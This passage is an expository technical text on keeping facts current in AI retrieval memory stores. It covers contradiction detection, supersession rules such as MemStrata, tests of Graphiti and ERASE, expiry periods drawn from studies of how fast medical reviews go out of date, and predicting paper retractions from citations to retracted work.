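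The similarity between two statements doesn't reliably show whether they contradict each other. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "The timeout is 3600 seconds" are contradictory but differ by only one number, while two ways of stating the same timeout may share few words. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) scored 98 pairs of statements for similarity. Contradictory pairs averaged 0.81, compared with 0.80 for pairs that restated the same fact. The score separated restatements from all other pairs only a little better than chance (0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

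Yadav's own system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead:

1. Software breaks a new statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080".
2. It looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation.
3. If that entry has the same value, the new statement is a duplicate. If the value differs, the software gives the old entry an end date, links it to its replacement and stores the new statement as current.
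4. Searches return only current entries.

Unlike overwriting, this keeps the old entry, so a curator could undo a false match.

Yadav tested the rule on 90 changes to software projects, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. When the answering model was not allowed to decline, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary similarity search, depending on the kind of change, and in 0% to 3% with MemStrata. On facts that had not changed, MemStrata's accuracy was similar to that of ordinary search, at 82% versus 86% on one test and 30% for both on a harder one.

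The rule applies only after the software has found a match, which is the hard step. In Yadav's tests, the old and new statements were identical except for the changed value, and the rule caught about 97% of the changes. On messier text, the figure dropped to about 44%. Yadav considered that test flawed and left it out of the main results, but a similar drop in practice would leave more than half of the old values stored as current.

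Systems already in use have other weaknesses. Murshed tested several on 150 facts. Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, correctly marked the old statement as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the marks and put a current statement first for only 35% of the questions. Ranking valid entries first raised this to 83%. Murshed also rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a language model edits related entries whenever a new statement arrives. It reached 95% with GLM-4.6 and 85% with Qwen2.5 14B. With Qwen, the search results contained no version of the fact in 13% of cases, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't mention.

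A stored fact can expire without a new statement that directly contradicts it. If an assistant has stored that a user cycles to her office in Leeds, and she later mentions that she has moved to Madrid, her new statement isn't about cycling, so a rule that compares subjects and relations will keep the old entry. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 of these implied conflicts. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the update, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

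All of these methods also depend on identifying which statement is newer. In Murshed's tests, shuffling the dates reduced the score for sorting by date from 93% to 48%, about the level of plain similarity search. Overwriting goes by order of arrival, so this did not affect it, but shuffling the arrival order reduced its score from 97% to 47%. In a milder test, the older statement arrived last for a tenth of the facts, as when somebody enters an old report late. Overwriting fell to 88%, while a version that overwrote only when the incoming statement had a later date stayed at 97%.

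### Expiry dates

A store can also set a date after which somebody must check an entry again. To choose that date, a developer needs to know how long such entries usually stay accurate. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, measured this for 100 reviews of medical treatments published from 1995 to 2005.

The researchers looked for later evidence important enough to justify updating a review. Evidence counted if it changed the statistical significance of a main result or of an effect on deaths, or changed the size of such an effect by at least half. New information about harm and other findings that would affect doctors' decisions also counted. They found such evidence for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time until it appeared was 5.5 years.

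Individual reviews varied widely. The next table applies the figures to a store that gives every review the same expiry date:

| Expiry date, counted from publication | Reviews that needed an update by then | Reviews that expired without needing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 85% |
| 2 years | 23% | 77% |
| 5.5 years | 50% | 50% |

A short expiry period catches problems sooner but sends many sound reviews back for checking. If a fact-checker treated expired entries as false, most of its rejections under a two-year rule would be mistaken at first. Expiry should therefore trigger a new search for evidence, and the verdict should stay open until that search is finished.

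No age stands out as the right time to check a review. If reviews went out of date at a constant rate with a median of 5.5 years, 22% would need an update within two years, which is almost exactly the share observed. US medical guidelines, by contrast, seemed to go out of date mostly after several years.

The date of the last search for studies would be a better starting point than the publication date for measuring a review's age. Authors finish searching some time before they publish, so a store that counts from publication treats a review as newer than its evidence. For 7% of the reviews, the important new evidence had appeared before the review did.

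Different subjects need different periods. Shojania and colleagues found that reviews of cardiovascular treatments needed updates at 2.7 times the rate of others. Karhade proposes learning a separate shelf life for each kind of fact from how often it has changed before. In one worked example, a melanoma patient's blood pressure has a shelf life of four days, a treatment 98 days and a gene mutation 3,847 days (more than ten years). Suppose the patient's records contain a blood pressure reading from day 108, the mutation from day 50 and a treatment from day 200. On day 210, a program using these shelf lives would prompt for a new blood pressure reading and accept the other two entries. It would accept the treatment entry even if the doctor had changed the drug on day 205 and nobody had recorded the change.

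### Predicting which papers journals will retract

A system could warn about unreliable papers before any notice is issued if those papers shared a trait, and citing retracted work may be one. The Feet of Clay Detector already flags papers that cite retracted work, and its developer has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* tests whether citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. Its author, Hossein Mohasel Arjomandi, counted each paper's references to work already retracted by the end of January 2024, then checked whether the paper itself was retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. Journals retracted 4,323 of the papers in that period, or about four in every 10,000.

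Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted themselves. Journals later retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work, 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper and 0.51% of those that cited two. Some journals publish many bad papers that cite each other, which could explain the pattern, so Mohasel Arjomandi also compared papers within the same journal and year. Those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of retraction.

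As a way of finding bad papers, it performed poorly:

| Papers flagged | Number flagged | Later retracted | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers that cite retracted work | 218,561 | 683 | 0.3% |
| The 1,000 with the most retracted references | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| The same, leaving out reviews | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |

Even the broadest rule missed 3,640 of the 4,323 retractions (84%), because those papers cited no retracted work. Many of the false alarms were reviews. They have long reference lists and made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, but journals almost never retracted them. Mohasel Arjomandi thought of excluding reviews only after seeing the results, so the 2.2% needs to be confirmed on new data.

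Some of the apparent false alarms may turn out to be right, because the study followed papers for less than three years and journals never retract some papers that deserve it. But a fact-checker that rejected everything on the list of 1,000 would have rejected 991 papers that had not been retracted by October 2026. The list is more useful for deciding which papers a curator should read first.

A journal's past retraction rate predicted retractions better for a short time. Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the test from the end of September 2023, just before publishers retracted thousands of papers in a few months. Of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by their journal's rate, 68 were later retracted. When the test was run from the end of January 2024, after that wave had passed, one of the top 1,000 was later retracted.

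### What a store can't find out by itself

Suppose a store received the statement that Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe but never received the later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Its contents would be the same if he had never changed teams, so a program that works only from those contents must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Better matching doesn't help, because the store has no second statement to match.

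The low error rates for MemStrata and for overwriting are consistent with this, because the replacement always arrived in both sets of tests. The rates measure how well a system handles the updates it receives. A store that misses one update in ten will keep the old version of roughly a tenth of the facts that changed, however good its rule is.

A system with a clock can only estimate the probability that a stored fact has expired. If cyclists changed teams at a constant rate of 20% a year (an invented figure), a three-year-old entry for a rider's team would have about a 45% chance of being out of date. That is a good reason to check the entry, but the estimate would be the same whether or not the rider had moved.

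Silence from a source of updates is also informative only if the source is reliable. Take 1,000 stored facts, of which 100 have changed:

| Invented example | Facts with no report of a change | Of these, changed | Chance that an unreported fact is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source reports 90% of changes | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| The source has stopped working | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A program can detect that updates from a whole source have stopped. Crossref updates the Retraction Watch file on working days, so if a program's copy hasn't changed for a month, the connection is probably broken. A single missing report is much harder to notice. The paper marked as retracted on 1 December 2025 was still missing from the file four months later, even though Crossref was updating the file normally.

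There are partial exceptions. A rule with a stated end date expires on schedule, and a person's place of birth doesn't change. A language model may know that presidents serve limited terms and doubt an entry that lists a president from 20 years ago as the current one. But someone outside the store supplied the date or the general knowledge, and neither helps detect an unexpected change such as Maduro's capture.

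The remaining option is to look outside the store when a claim matters. To detect a retraction, a checker can query Crossref and PubMed when it gives its verdict, which removes the delay caused by an old local copy. It has no such register for superseded findings, so somebody has to read the newer papers, as UniProt's curators did for SIRT5. Neither method can find an error that nobody has made public, and journals often take years to retract a paper.
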